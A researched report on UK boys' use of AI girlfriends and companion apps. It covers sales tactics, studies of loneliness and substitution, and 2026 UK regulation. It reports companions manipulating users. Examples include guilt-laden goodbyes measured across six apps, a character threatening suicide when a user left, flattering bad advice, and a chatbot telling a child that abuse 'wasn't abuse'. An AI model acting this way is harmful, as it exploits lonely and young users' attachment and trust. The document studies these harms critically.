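Some apps use people's affection for their companions to sell things. Replika displayed the user's companion behind its subscription offers, and the character responded warmly to purchases made for it. Gill describes "pay to keep me close" offers that follow emotional conversations. Chambers told Mowbray that apps encourage users to buy their partners virtual roses, jewellery and chocolates. He said this seems normal to young people who already pay for a new gun in Fortnite.

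John created a girlfriend called Alex "as a laugh", but soon looked forward to messaging her and told her things he couldn't tell his friends or his mother. Alex sent him a few pictures at first, and then he paid for more because he "kind of fell in love with her". His phone was on his mother's bill, and she found out about Alex after noticing charges of £5 or £10 and then one of £50. John told Mowbray that he still missed Alex.

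Mowbray writes that paid versions often cost less than £1 a week, but John's charges show that a boy can spend much more than the subscription price if pictures cost extra.

### Keeping the conversation going

Many companion characters end their messages with a question. When a 19-year-old in Chen and Hiniker's study told his AI girlfriend that its words had made him feel better, it asked him to describe the feeling further. Another participant said of her companion, "Every time I said something, she had something else to ask me."

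Saying goodbye does not always end the conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps respond when a user leaves. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a character and then said goodbye. The researchers did this 200 times per app and checked whether each reply to the goodbye put emotional pressure on the user to stay.

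| App | Replies that put pressure on the user |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average was 37.4% excluding Flourish, a mental wellbeing app. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the character, or hinted that the user would miss something. Some described the character physically stopping the user from leaving.

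The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. They had 1,161 American adults chat with a bot for 15 minutes and say goodbye, and randomly varied its reply. After a friendly goodbye, people stayed another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Those who got a needy reply begging them not to leave stayed for 42 seconds.

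Participants stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. Curiosity explained the effect of the "one more thing" message, while anger led people to reply to several of the others. Many replied out of politeness. Of 250 conversations in which people kept writing, 43% contained a polite reply and 75% contained a repeated statement that the person was leaving. In another experiment, manipulative goodbyes also made people more inclined to quit the app.

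These adults were 42 on average and had talked to the bot for only 15 minutes, so the results may not apply to a 14-year-old who has talked to the same character for months. He might find it harder to leave, or might have learned to ignore the pleading.

It is also unclear how much of this the companies intend. De Freitas and colleagues believe that some platforms actively exploit the moment when a user says goodbye, but they recorded only the replies, not the instructions given to the models. A model told to play a devoted girlfriend could produce a clingy goodbye without being instructed to, because such goodbyes are common in fiction. Even so, Flourish's result shows that a company can avoid such replies.

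AI companions can send far worse messages when users try to break up with them. When the woman with the possessive Character.AI boyfriend tried to leave him, he threatened to kill himself. She told Chen and Hiniker that this scared her even though she knew he wasn't real.

### How an assistant becomes a partner

General assistants now share some features with companion apps. Many can remember facts about a user, speak aloud and adopt a tone on request. They usually lack a ready-made character, but a user can create one by giving the assistant a name and a personality.

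Six of the 16 people in Chen and Hiniker's study had a relationship with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok or DeepSeek. One woman's relationship began after the AI wrote an essay on a topic they had been discussing and thanked "my human partner" at the end. When she asked what that meant, it asked whether she would be willing to be its partner, and she said yes.

Others form a relationship with an AI gradually. *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026) describes a 44-year-old American who first used AI for tasks such as working out the calories in her dogs' food. She later came to love a customised version of Claude called Theodore. "I didn't go in to set up an AI companion," she said, "it just kind of happened."

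A parent who checks a boy's phone only for companion apps could therefore miss an AI partner. But these examples all involve adults, and they don't show how often boys use assistants this way.

### The reasons boys gave

Boys said AI partners appeal because they come with no expectations or pressure (54%), let users decide when to engage (50%) and are "easier than dating" (49%). Many may have been guessing why other boys have an AI partner. The two other reasons, asking questions without embarrassment (43%) and getting instant replies (41%), are about chatbots in general.

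The relationship does start without pressure. A boy doesn't have to ask a character out, and she won't turn him down or tell her friends what he said. But some characters become demanding. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants told her AI partner every morning that she loved him, and he kept asking whether she meant it. When a man said he was tired of studying, his companion replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved.

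Boys also have only partial control over when they talk. A boy can close the app whenever he likes, and no real person is waiting for him, but apps can try to influence his decision with notifications, daily rewards and pleading goodbyes. The chatbot does reply within seconds, though, even at two in the morning when his friends are asleep.

The apps are easier than dating partly because the characters tend to agree with the user. Gill cites Wheatley Institute research in which half of young men found AI romantic companions easier to talk to, and a third said theirs understood them better. But a companion that agrees with the user can give bad advice. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants said she gave up easily when things got hard, her companion called retreating "a very smart thing to do", which led her to trust it more.

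Being able to ask questions without embarrassment may be the most useful of the five. Teenage boys have many questions about their bodies and feelings that they would rather not ask a parent, and one boy said there was "nothing that I can't ask it". The danger is that a chatbot may answer a serious question wrongly. Lewis Keller of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, told Mowbray about a child who described abuse to a chatbot and was told that it "wasn't abuse".

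### Stigma, and boys who stopped

Chambers told Mowbray that some boys were proud of their AI partners, while others saw having one as a sign of failure with real girls. Ella, a 14-year-old, said children often keep AI companions secret because opinion is split between "cool" and "neckbeard". When a girl in her class said she had one, the others envied and pitied her in almost equal numbers.

The two boys in Mowbray's article differed in how secretive they were. John never told his friends about Alex because he knew they would make fun of him. After school, Simon showed other children explicit chats with several AI girlfriends, and one child told their parents, who contacted the school. Simon's family replaced his smartphone with a phone that has no internet access. His mother said the loneliness he confessed to affected her most.

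Other boys don't want an AI companion, and most of those in the 2025 survey rejected the idea of an AI friend. One boy in *Boys and Bots* had tried a chatbot and given it up. He told Male Allies UK that it was fun at first and "felt like a game", but then it began suggesting that he do things that "didn't feel right". The organisation does not say which app he used, what it suggested, or how many boys have stopped using chatbots.

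Adults also end these relationships, as six of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants had. One woman decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed the support, but her companion's farewell made her doubt the decision. When she logged back in years later for the study, the character told her it had missed her.

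## Whether AI companions take the place of friends and dating

### The argument for substitution

In its 2025 report, Male Allies UK warned of "real-world consequences" for boys who design every detail of an AI girlfriend, as Claridge reported. The organisation argues that a boy learns nothing about rejection or boundaries from an AI partner that cannot refuse him. Three academics expressed a similar view to Royle for Fortune.

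Pierluigi Casale, head of AI at the online institute OPIT, said real relationships teach "negotiation, empathy, rejection, compromise, and social confidence", while an AI companion can imitate intimacy without most of the friction. Raoul Kübler of ESSEC Business School thinks boys who date an AI are unconsciously training themselves to expect relationships without compromise. Alessia Paccagnini of University College Dublin said people who can design a companion who never disappoints them have less incentive to invest in imperfect friendships.

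The argument is that boys who use AI companions see less of their friends, never learn to handle a refusal and come to see real people as hard work. Any of these could be true without the others. A boy who talks to an AI girlfriend only in bed, when his friends are asleep, loses no time with them, but he may still come to expect a real girlfriend to agree with everything he says.

Some AI partners do push back, by acting jealous or demanding. But a boy who dislikes how a character behaves can delete it and design another, which he can't do with a classmate.

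### What the survey can show

The *Boys and Bots* report includes the heading "Substitution of real relationships is emerging". The main figures Male Allies UK gives for this are the 36% of boys who prefer AI to friends and family "at times" and the 26% who find the attention and connection they get from chatbots better than their real life.

A chatbot substitutes for people when a boy gives it time or trust he would otherwise have given them. To show this, researchers need some idea of what he would have done without the chatbot. A one-time survey with no comparison group of boys without chatbots can't provide that.

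The 26% could include a boy who drifted away from attentive friends after he found a chatbot. It could also include a boy who had eaten lunch alone for two years before he downloaded one, and who has lost nothing to it.

The 36% figure has a similar problem. A boy who would rather ask a chatbot whether a girl's message means she likes him might otherwise have asked a friend, searched the web or kept the question to himself. With dating, it is even less clear what an AI partner replaces. Many 12- and 13-year-olds have never had a girlfriend, so time with an AI girlfriend may replace gaming, television or sleep.

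A third factor may also cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use. *Loneliness, isolation and social connection among boys and young men in England* (Khriakova, Redgate and colleagues, 2026), a report for the British government, analysed two national surveys of boys and young men aged 10 to 25. Those who had been bullied were much more likely to feel lonely often. So were those in poor mental health. Among 16- to 25-year-olds, a third of those with mental distress often felt lonely, compared with 6% of the others. Bullying might lead boys both to lose friends and to start talking to chatbots, and a survey would then link chatbot use with loneliness even if neither had caused the other.

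Repeating the survey would help, but a fall in the time boys spend with friends would not be enough to blame chatbots, because people were already talking to each other less before ChatGPT existed. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an analysis of 22 studies in which more than 2,000 people aged 10 to 94 carried devices that recorded snippets of their day. Between 2005 and 2019, the number of words they spoke per day fell by an average of 338 each year, a total drop of 28%.

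Gill cites a finding that one in five American teenagers told Common Sense Media they spent at least as much time with AI companions as with their friends. This comes closer to measuring time, but it doesn't show how much time they spent with either, so a boy who never sees friends could truthfully give this answer after a ten-minute chat.

### The case for companions

Gill reviewed the subject for the American Institute for Boys and Men, a research organisation, and concluded: "Evidence is weak, potential benefits are significant, yet risks are high." He begins his case for the benefits with the lack of support many boys have. The share of American men with no close friends rose from 3% in 1990 to 15% in 2021. About a third of boys and young men have no adult man to ask for help with schoolwork or relationships.

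A companion may give a boy in that position something to talk to without replacing anyone. In the Internet Matters survey that Gill cites, a quarter of vulnerable British children said they used chatbots because they had nobody else to talk to, compared with 9% of all children.

Companions may also let boys practise talking to people. A shy boy can try out an apology or admit that he is upset without being laughed at if he gets it wrong. Gill cites studies in which autistic people and people with ADHD used companions to rehearse encounters that made them anxious.

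A 2026 experiment reported by the Association for Psychological Science supports the idea of rehearsal. Researchers asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and half talked to an AI about something unrelated. Those who had rehearsed were more likely to have the real conversation, and they did not rate it any worse, even though the AI had probably been more agreeable than the real person.

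That result doesn't apply directly to AI partners. The people in the experiment used the AI to prepare for talking to a particular person. A boy with an AI girlfriend may have no real girl in mind, and the company that runs the app has a commercial reason to keep him talking to the character.

Gill expects isolated boys to have the most to gain from an AI companion that listens patiently, but also to be the most likely to become dependent on one. He says researchers do not yet know whether companions strengthen or replace real relationships over time.

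### Trials of loneliness

A randomised trial is the best way to separate the effect of a chatbot from the traits of the people who choose to use one. Researchers assign people to groups at random, so the groups should be alike at the start, and any later difference beyond chance comes from what the groups did.

The best-known evidence that companions help is *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by Julian De Freitas and three co-authors. In a week-long study, people felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot than before it. On four of the seven days, they were also clearly less lonely than a comparison group. In another experiment, companions relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person did, according to the abstract of the 2026 journal version.

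A week is too short to show whether people's friendships change. Relief from loneliness could even make AI companions more likely to replace friendships, because a boy who no longer feels lonely has less reason to message a friend. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, De Freitas counts young men in their teens and 20s among the loneliest groups and thinks chatbots for them would need careful instructions and perhaps regulation.

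The benefit disappeared in a trial that measured loneliness later. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that researchers split 296 first-term university students into three groups for two weeks. One group chatted daily with Sam, a chatbot the team designed as an ideal supportive friend. Another texted a fellow student they did not know, and the rest wrote a one-sentence diary entry.

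Only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam improved students' mood after a chat but reduced their loneliness no more than the diary did. Timing may explain why De Freitas's results differ, because he measured loneliness just after each session, while these students filled in the main questionnaire on day 15.

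Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to return the empathy when texting a person. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suspects that chatbots don't give people the chance to support someone else. The researchers note that the trial does not show that chatbots make people lonelier, and that new students have plenty of other company. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, compares chatbots to crisps, which are worth eating if you are starving but shouldn't replace better food.

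In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), by Guingrich and Graziano, participants either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. On days 7 and 14, its users expressed more desire to connect with others than the word-game players did (average scores of 1.95 and 1.46 on day 7). This is the opposite of withdrawal, but the scores don't show whether users sought out more company.

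*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the trial had 183 participants and that, four weeks after it ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. With about 90 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a small effect. It would have had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was about 0.4 standard deviations or larger. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary, and researchers often call a difference of 0.2 standard deviations small and one of 0.5 medium.

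### Trials of attachment and contact with people

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They asked 981 adults, aged 40 on average, to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to type or speak to it, and to discuss personal subjects, impersonal ones or anything they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4 and time with family and friends on a scale from 0 to 5.

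Over the four weeks, people became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier and socialised less, even after the researchers allowed for how lonely and sociable they were at the start. The regression coefficients for daily time were 0.03 for loneliness and −0.05 for socialising.

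The second result is consistent with substitution but doesn't prove it, because people chose how long to chat. Someone whose best friend moved away in the second week might well socialise less, feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more. The researchers did assign conversation topics at random. People told to discuss personal subjects became slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but also less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

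In a British trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how much an AI behaved like a friend. A sample of 2,028 adults that matched the UK population talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of one language model by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal activity. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in a relationship, while the coldest was formal and distant.

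People who talked to the warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Yet their social health, a score that combined loneliness with ties to family and friends, was almost the same as that of people who talked to the cold versions. It was 0.04 standard deviations better with the warm versions (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10).

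Four weeks of short chats with a warm AI therefore probably do little more harm to an adult's social life than chats with a cold one, though this comparison would miss any harm that both kinds cause. There were also early signs of dependency. Among all participants, 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who talk to a warm AI instead of a cold one, one more develops this pattern.

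An American trial gives some support to Kübler's worry about expectations. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 adults to a flattering AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks.

At the end of the study, people with the flattering AI were less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one, averaging 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. But they spent just as much time with others. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single conversation with a flattering AI made participants expect that a friend, relative or partner would take more effort to understand them.

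The effect on satisfaction was small, and satisfaction was not one of the trial's main outcomes. The flattering AI gave advice and did not play a character or a romantic partner. AI partners also tend to agree with their users, so they could have the same effect, perhaps a stronger one, but the trial did not test this.

The clearest evidence that AI can displace contact with people comes from a study of ordinary ChatGPT use. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American users to give up AI assistants, about half of them for 14 days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked the most popular services.

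Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, and the frequency of meeting others in person rose by 0.18 standard deviations more. These effects are small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had given up AI for longer would be less lonely about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after people could use AI again.

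Some participants said they had asked relatives or colleagues for the help they usually got from ChatGPT, such as recipes or ideas for work. About 84% had used it mostly for practical tasks. If the same applies to schoolboys, a boy who asks ChatGPT to explain his maths homework may be losing a conversation with a classmate, and far more boys use it for homework than have an AI girlfriend.

The trial has weaknesses. People knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks earned an $80 bonus, compared with less than $6 for the others. By the end, 26% of the one-day group had dropped out, compared with 14% of the 14-day group. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this, but the result could be wrong if the people who left differed in unmeasured ways. Of the people in the 14-day group who finished, 42% reported little or no change in their social lives.

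### Studies that follow the same people

Trials last weeks, while a boy might talk to an AI partner for years. Studies that question the same people repeatedly can cover longer periods and show which change came first, although they can't rule out other causes.

Dunnigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). People who felt more emotionally isolated went on to use chatbots more for company. When people's use of chatbots for company rose, they felt more isolated four months later. These results suggest that isolation and using chatbots for company reinforce each other.

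The evidence that chatbot use makes people feel more isolated comes from a single survey question. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, they again found that poorly connected people turned to chatbots, but did not find that chatbots reduced their connections. The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier. Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory and urge caution.

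*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the subject of AI partners because it studied Character.AI users. It surveyed 1,182 adults and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person (0.17 standard deviations less for each additional standard deviation of intensity). People who spent less time with others also had lower well-being.

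Zhang and colleagues see this as support for displacement. But they measured time with other people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether it had fallen since the first. Heavy users may have been spending little time with people all along. The researchers also lost 63% of the original sample, mostly because people had left the survey platform. Of the 331 people who were still using chatbots, only 3.6%, or about 12, described theirs as a romantic or intimate partner.

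Research on what users write online is just as mixed. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) summarises a study by Yuan and colleagues, who combined interviews with social media posts. Interviewed users of AI companions described emotional support and chances to rehearse social situations, but several kinds of distress became more common in users' posts.

Folk and Dunn studied adults, as did Zhang and colleagues. Gill proposes two studies that would be more relevant to boys. One would follow companion users for 6 to 18 months and record how much they see other people. The other would compare the social development of adolescents who use companions often, occasionally or never.

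### Correlations among young people

Surveys that question people only once have reached younger users, but they can't show what causes what. Arvidsson (2026) surveyed 401 men in the UK aged 18 to 25 for *Digital companions*, a student study at Durham University. The study measured "relational" use of AI by how far the men agreed with statements such as "I think of my AI as something like a companion or friend". The table gives the correlation of relational use with other traits, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one.

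| Trait | Correlation with relational use |
|---|---|
| Hostile sexism (openly negative attitudes to women) | 0.44 |
| Entitlement (a belief that one deserves more than others) | 0.35 |
| Benevolent sexism (protective but old-fashioned attitudes to women) | 0.27 |
| Loneliness | 0.18 |
| Well-being | −0.01 |
| Feeling supported by friends, family or a partner | −0.06 |

The link with loneliness is weak. The two traits share about 3% of their variation between people, a figure found by squaring the correlation. Men who treated AI as a companion were no worse off in general well-being than other men and felt almost as well supported, though a small gap in support appeared once Arvidsson adjusted for how often they used AI.

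The link with hostile sexism is much stronger, at about 19%, and is relevant to Chambers's fear that AI girlfriends could lead to misogyny. But Arvidsson suggests that men who already resent women may be attracted to a companion they can control, and also cites theories that using AI makes people feel more entitled. The survey can't distinguish between these two explanations. Some of the link may also come from men who tend to agree with any statement, because the questions on sexism, entitlement and relational use all asked how far they agreed.

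Research on school-age users has found something similar. Arvidsson cites a Danish study of high schools by Herbener and Damholdt, in which students who turned to chatbots for emotional support, often to deal with bad feelings, felt lonelier than the others. These seem more likely to be lonely students looking for help than popular students giving up their friends. Gallup also found more loneliness among young people who used AI as a companion, but could not determine whether the loneliness or the AI use came first.

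Romantic users may be especially likely to struggle. In a survey that Gill cites, over half of the men who used AI for romantic or sexual companionship scored above the usual threshold for depression risk. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with few social ties who turned to companions for emotional support. Its headline goes further than this correlation allows, because unhappy people with few friends have an obvious reason to look for support.

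### The career claim

Fortune's warning that AI girlfriends could make boys "unemployable" depends on three steps. An AI partner would have to reduce a boy's contact with real people, the lost contact would have to weaken his social skills or leave him with fewer useful acquaintances, and this would have to harm his career. Royle cites no data on the careers of people with AI partners.

Royle instead points to reports that employers are firing recent graduates at record rates, often for poor social skills. Most of these graduates were already about 18 or older when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so AI girlfriends in their early teens can't be the reason for any lack of social skills. Royle also quotes chief executives who credit their success to friendships they made early in their careers, but the article leaves out people who made just as many friends and never became chief executives.

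Paccagnini's point about contacts is more plausible. People do hear about jobs through acquaintances, and a boy who gives up his friends will have fewer contacts. But this only applies if an AI girlfriend replaces his friends. A boy who messages one at bedtime and plays football on Saturdays still meets people who may one day recommend him for a job.

British data offer little support for the claim that loneliness harms careers. Khriakova and colleagues analysed two surveys, though neither analysis was about AI. In one survey, young men who were not in work, education or training were more likely to feel lonely often. In the other, the link disappeared after the researchers accounted for bullying, social media use and support from friends and family. Even a consistent link would not show that loneliness was the cause, because losing a job can also make a man lonely.

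Kübler also told Royle that boys who are used to talking to AI may have a "genuine head start" when they look for work. This is a guess too, and flirting with a character on Candy AI is very different from using AI to prepare a budget.

It is too early to test either prediction on the boys in the survey. The youngest were 12 in January 2026 and will turn 18 in 2031 at the earliest.

### From adults to boys of 12 to 16

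None of the trials tested boys of this age or reported an effect on dating. They also can't test the central claim about skills, since the fear is that a 13-year-old who uses an AI companion will never learn how to take rejection. The MIT and OpenAI trial followed adults for four weeks, and a 40-year-old in it would already have had decades to learn.

Other differences between boys and adults could make the effects on boys weaker or stronger. A 14-year-old has to spend his school days with classmates, so a chatbot cannot easily replace all his company, while an adult who lives alone may go days without a conversation. But a boy could still spend his evenings with a chatbot and avoid asking anyone out.

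The amount and kind of use matter as well. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial talked to ChatGPT for an average of just over five minutes a day. A boy with an AI partner may spend hours with a character that flirts with him, on an app with features that prolong use. An adult trial could therefore underestimate the harm to a heavy user. Boys also may not get the relief from loneliness that De Freitas and his co-authors measured.

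The evidence from adults makes it unlikely that a few minutes a day with a friendly chatbot quickly cuts people off from their friends. It gives some support to the idea that flattery makes real company less satisfying, and that even practical use of AI replaces some conversations. The effects may not be the same size in a 13-year-old, but the same mechanisms could be at work.

With parents' permission, researchers could adapt the design that Zhao and colleagues used. They could recruit boys who already talk to AI companions, ask a random half to stop for a few weeks, and record how much time both groups spend with friends. Recruiting existing users would avoid giving 13-year-olds AI girlfriends for an experiment, which would be hard to justify. Boys who had hidden an AI partner from their parents would be the hardest to recruit.

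## What UK rules and company policies require

When the boys answered the questionnaire in January 2026, British law set no minimum age for having an AI partner. Whether a companion app had any legal duty to protect children depended on features most boys would not notice, such as web search.

### Which chatbots the Online Safety Act covers

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires certain internet companies to assess and reduce the risk of harm to their users, especially children. Ofcom enforces the Act and can fine companies that break it. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), the Act applies to three kinds of service:

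- User-to-user services let people share messages, pictures or other material with each other, as social media does.
- Search services look through more than one website or database.
- Services that publish pornographic pictures, video or audio must use "highly effective" age checks to keep children out.

A chatbot is covered if it is one of these services or part of one. It falls outside the Act if users can talk only to the bot, it does not search several websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornographic content.

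A companion app could easily meet all three conditions. A character can play a boy's girlfriend using only its written description and some saved notes, without searching the web or putting him in touch with anyone else. If the app also blocks pornographic pictures, the company has no duty under the Act to keep a 12-year-old out. Ofcom's description of the pornography rule doesn't mention text, so an app whose only explicit content is text may also fall outside that rule.

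Small differences in design can bring an app under the Act. Character.AI lets people publish characters for others to talk to, so it probably counts as a user-to-user service. The Act already covers most of the chatbots that children use most, according to the government's July 2026 consultation response, *Growing up in the online world* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology).

Ofcom says the Online Safety Act's main duties on illegal content and children's safety apply to AI-generated material only if users share it with each other or find it through a search. Those duties may therefore not cover a private message from a company's own bot, even inside a social media app.

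### New powers in 2026

About three weeks after the boys answered the survey, the UK government announced an amendment that would let it require all chatbots to protect users from illegal content. In March, the House of Lords voted for a tougher measure that would make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* by the law firm RPC. The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act, and the final law takes that approach.

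Parliament passed two relevant Acts on 29 April 2026, but most of the changes for chatbots depend on regulations that ministers have not yet made.

| Rule | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Age checks on services that publish pornographic pictures, video or audio, including through chatbots | In force |
| Crime to create or request a fake intimate picture of an adult without consent | In force since 6 February 2026 |
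| Crime to make or supply a nudification tool | Passed in April 2026, apparently in force |
| Duties on all chatbots to deal with illegal content | Power in force, regulations to come |
| Minimum age of 18 for chatbots that mainly offer sexual relationships | Announced in June 2026, regulations to come |
| Regular breaks for under-18s who use chatbots | Announced in July 2026, regulations to come |
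| Ban on social media for under-16s | Announced in June 2026, due to start in spring 2027 |
| Blocking of nude pictures on children's phones and tablets | Bill promised in September 2026 |

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act's duties to any internet service that can generate AI content, including services based abroad. Ministers must put draft regulations before Parliament or report on their progress by 31 December 2026. No draft appears to have reached Parliament by early December.

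This power covers only illegal content and the use of AI to commit or assist certain serious offences. A character that pleads with a 13-year-old not to log off is doing nothing illegal, so the regulations would not stop it.

The other law, the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, can cover such behaviour. Part 3, *Online safety etc*, allows ministers to require companies to restrict children's access to particular services or features to protect them from a risk of harm, whether or not the content is illegal. According to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026), ministers must put regulations before Parliament within 12 months.

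### A minimum age for sexual chatbots

The government consulted the public from March to May 2026 and received 116,211 responses. It published its main decisions in a June progress statement, *Growing up in the online world* (2026). Under-18s will lose access to chatbots whose primary purpose is to provide sexual relationships. Children will still be able to use general chatbots, but users will have to prove they are over 18 to use features that allow sexually explicit conversation.

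In *Liz Kendall's statement on children and social media*, the then technology secretary told MPs that "today Britain is becoming the first country" to ban chatbots that offer sexualised content to under-18s, although no law changed that day.

It is also unclear whether the age limit will cover an AI girlfriend that never talks about sex. The progress statement refers only to sexual relationships. The press release, *Social media to be banned for under 16s in landmark government move*, defines a "romantic companion" as a chatbot that simulates "sexual relationships or roleplay". *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS, describes the limit as applying to chatbots that mainly offer "sexual or romantic role-play".

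Suppose a character calls a boy "darling", asks about his maths test and changes the subject when he mentions sex. CMS's wording would bar him from an app full of such characters, but the progress statement's narrower wording would not. The narrower wording would miss many of the relationships Male Allies UK describes, because much of the group's concern is about the lack of rejection and compromise, not only sex.

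The regulations will have to settle this. In Tech Policy Press' *Intimate functionality a phrase defining the next year of AI regulation*, the chair of a group that wrote a technical standard on AI that imitates empathy calls the drafting problem "genuinely hard". The standard, which the engineering body IEEE published in June 2026, covers general-purpose AI that companies market as companions or assistants.

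In July the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology added that chatbots must include regular breaks for everyone under 18. Experts will advise on how long and how frequent the breaks should be. Chatbots that businesses typically use, such as those for customer service, will be exempt. A break might interrupt a boy who would otherwise chat for hours, but notifications from a companion app could draw him back as soon as it ended. The plan has no overnight limit for chatbots, although social media companies will have to block 16- and 17-year-olds between midnight and 6am unless the teenagers change the setting.

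The government promised that the regulations following the social media ban would come within a year, so the chatbot rules should appear by July 2027. Keir Starmer's government, which launched the *Growing up in the online world* consultation, has since left office. Its successor kept the social media plan. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026), updated in September, still includes questions about chatbots and mandatory breaks.

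### Age checks in practice

Ofcom can already act against companion apps that show pornography to children. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into Novi, which runs an AI character service, over whether its age checks meet the Act's standard. According to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service*, the service had between 100,000 and 300,000 monthly users in the UK in late 2025. That figure covers all ages, so it doesn't show how many users were children.

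Character.AI went further than the law required. In October 2025 it announced that by 25 November it would end under-18s' access to open-ended chat, the free-form conversation that lets a user treat a character as a girlfriend or boyfriend.

The boys answered the questionnaire eight weeks after that deadline. By then, any boy who had given Character.AI his real age should have lost access to AI partners there. A boy who said he knew someone with an AI partner might have been thinking of a past relationship, a user with a false birth date, an adult or a different app. *Boys and Bots* doesn't identify which apps the boys had in mind.

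The new policy did not remove children's accounts, which still existed when the company went bankrupt. A new owner could also change the policy.

There is less evidence about how well other companion apps check ages. John, the 15-year-old in Mowbray's article, was able to use Candy AI, but that is only one case, and the app's checks may have changed since.

Age checks that only ask for a date of birth are easy to get past. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology cites Internet Matters research in which 32% of children admitted getting past an age check online. The most common method was entering a fake birth date, which 13% of 9- to 16-year-olds had done, while 9% had borrowed someone else's account. Stronger checks include estimating a person's age from their face, though a boy could still use an older brother's account.

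### Nudification tools

Since February 2026 it has been a crime to create a fake intimate picture of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Parliament passed the law in 2025. According to Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), the government brought it into force after a controversy over sexualised pictures people made with Grok, the AI on the social network X.

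Section 99 of the Crime and Policing Act, *Purported intimate image generators*, also makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer a tool for generating such pictures. The offence applies to the suppliers of nudification apps, not to boys who use them.

Boys who made sexual pictures of classmates were probably breaking the law even before the new Act. Osborne Clarke notes that making, possessing or sharing AI-generated child sexual abuse material was already illegal, and that law protects anyone under 18. The "almost one in ten" boys who said they had made sexual images of friends may have been admitting to a serious crime. Boys who had made such images had a strong reason to deny it, which is another reason to suspect that some of those who said yes were joking.

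The government also wants phones to block these pictures. In *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online* on 8 September, the culture secretary promised a law requiring major technology companies to build protections into children's devices. Apps that children use will also have to stop them from viewing or sharing nude images. Nandy did not mention chatbots, but device-level blocking could also block pictures from an AI girlfriend.

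### The argument over age bans

Campaigners wanted to ban under-16s from social media, not from AI partners. In the UK government's *Landmark consultation seeks views on major measures to protect children*, ministers acknowledged that many parents and campaign groups wanted such a ban, while children's charities and others warned that it could drive children elsewhere. The arguments on both sides also apply to chatbots.

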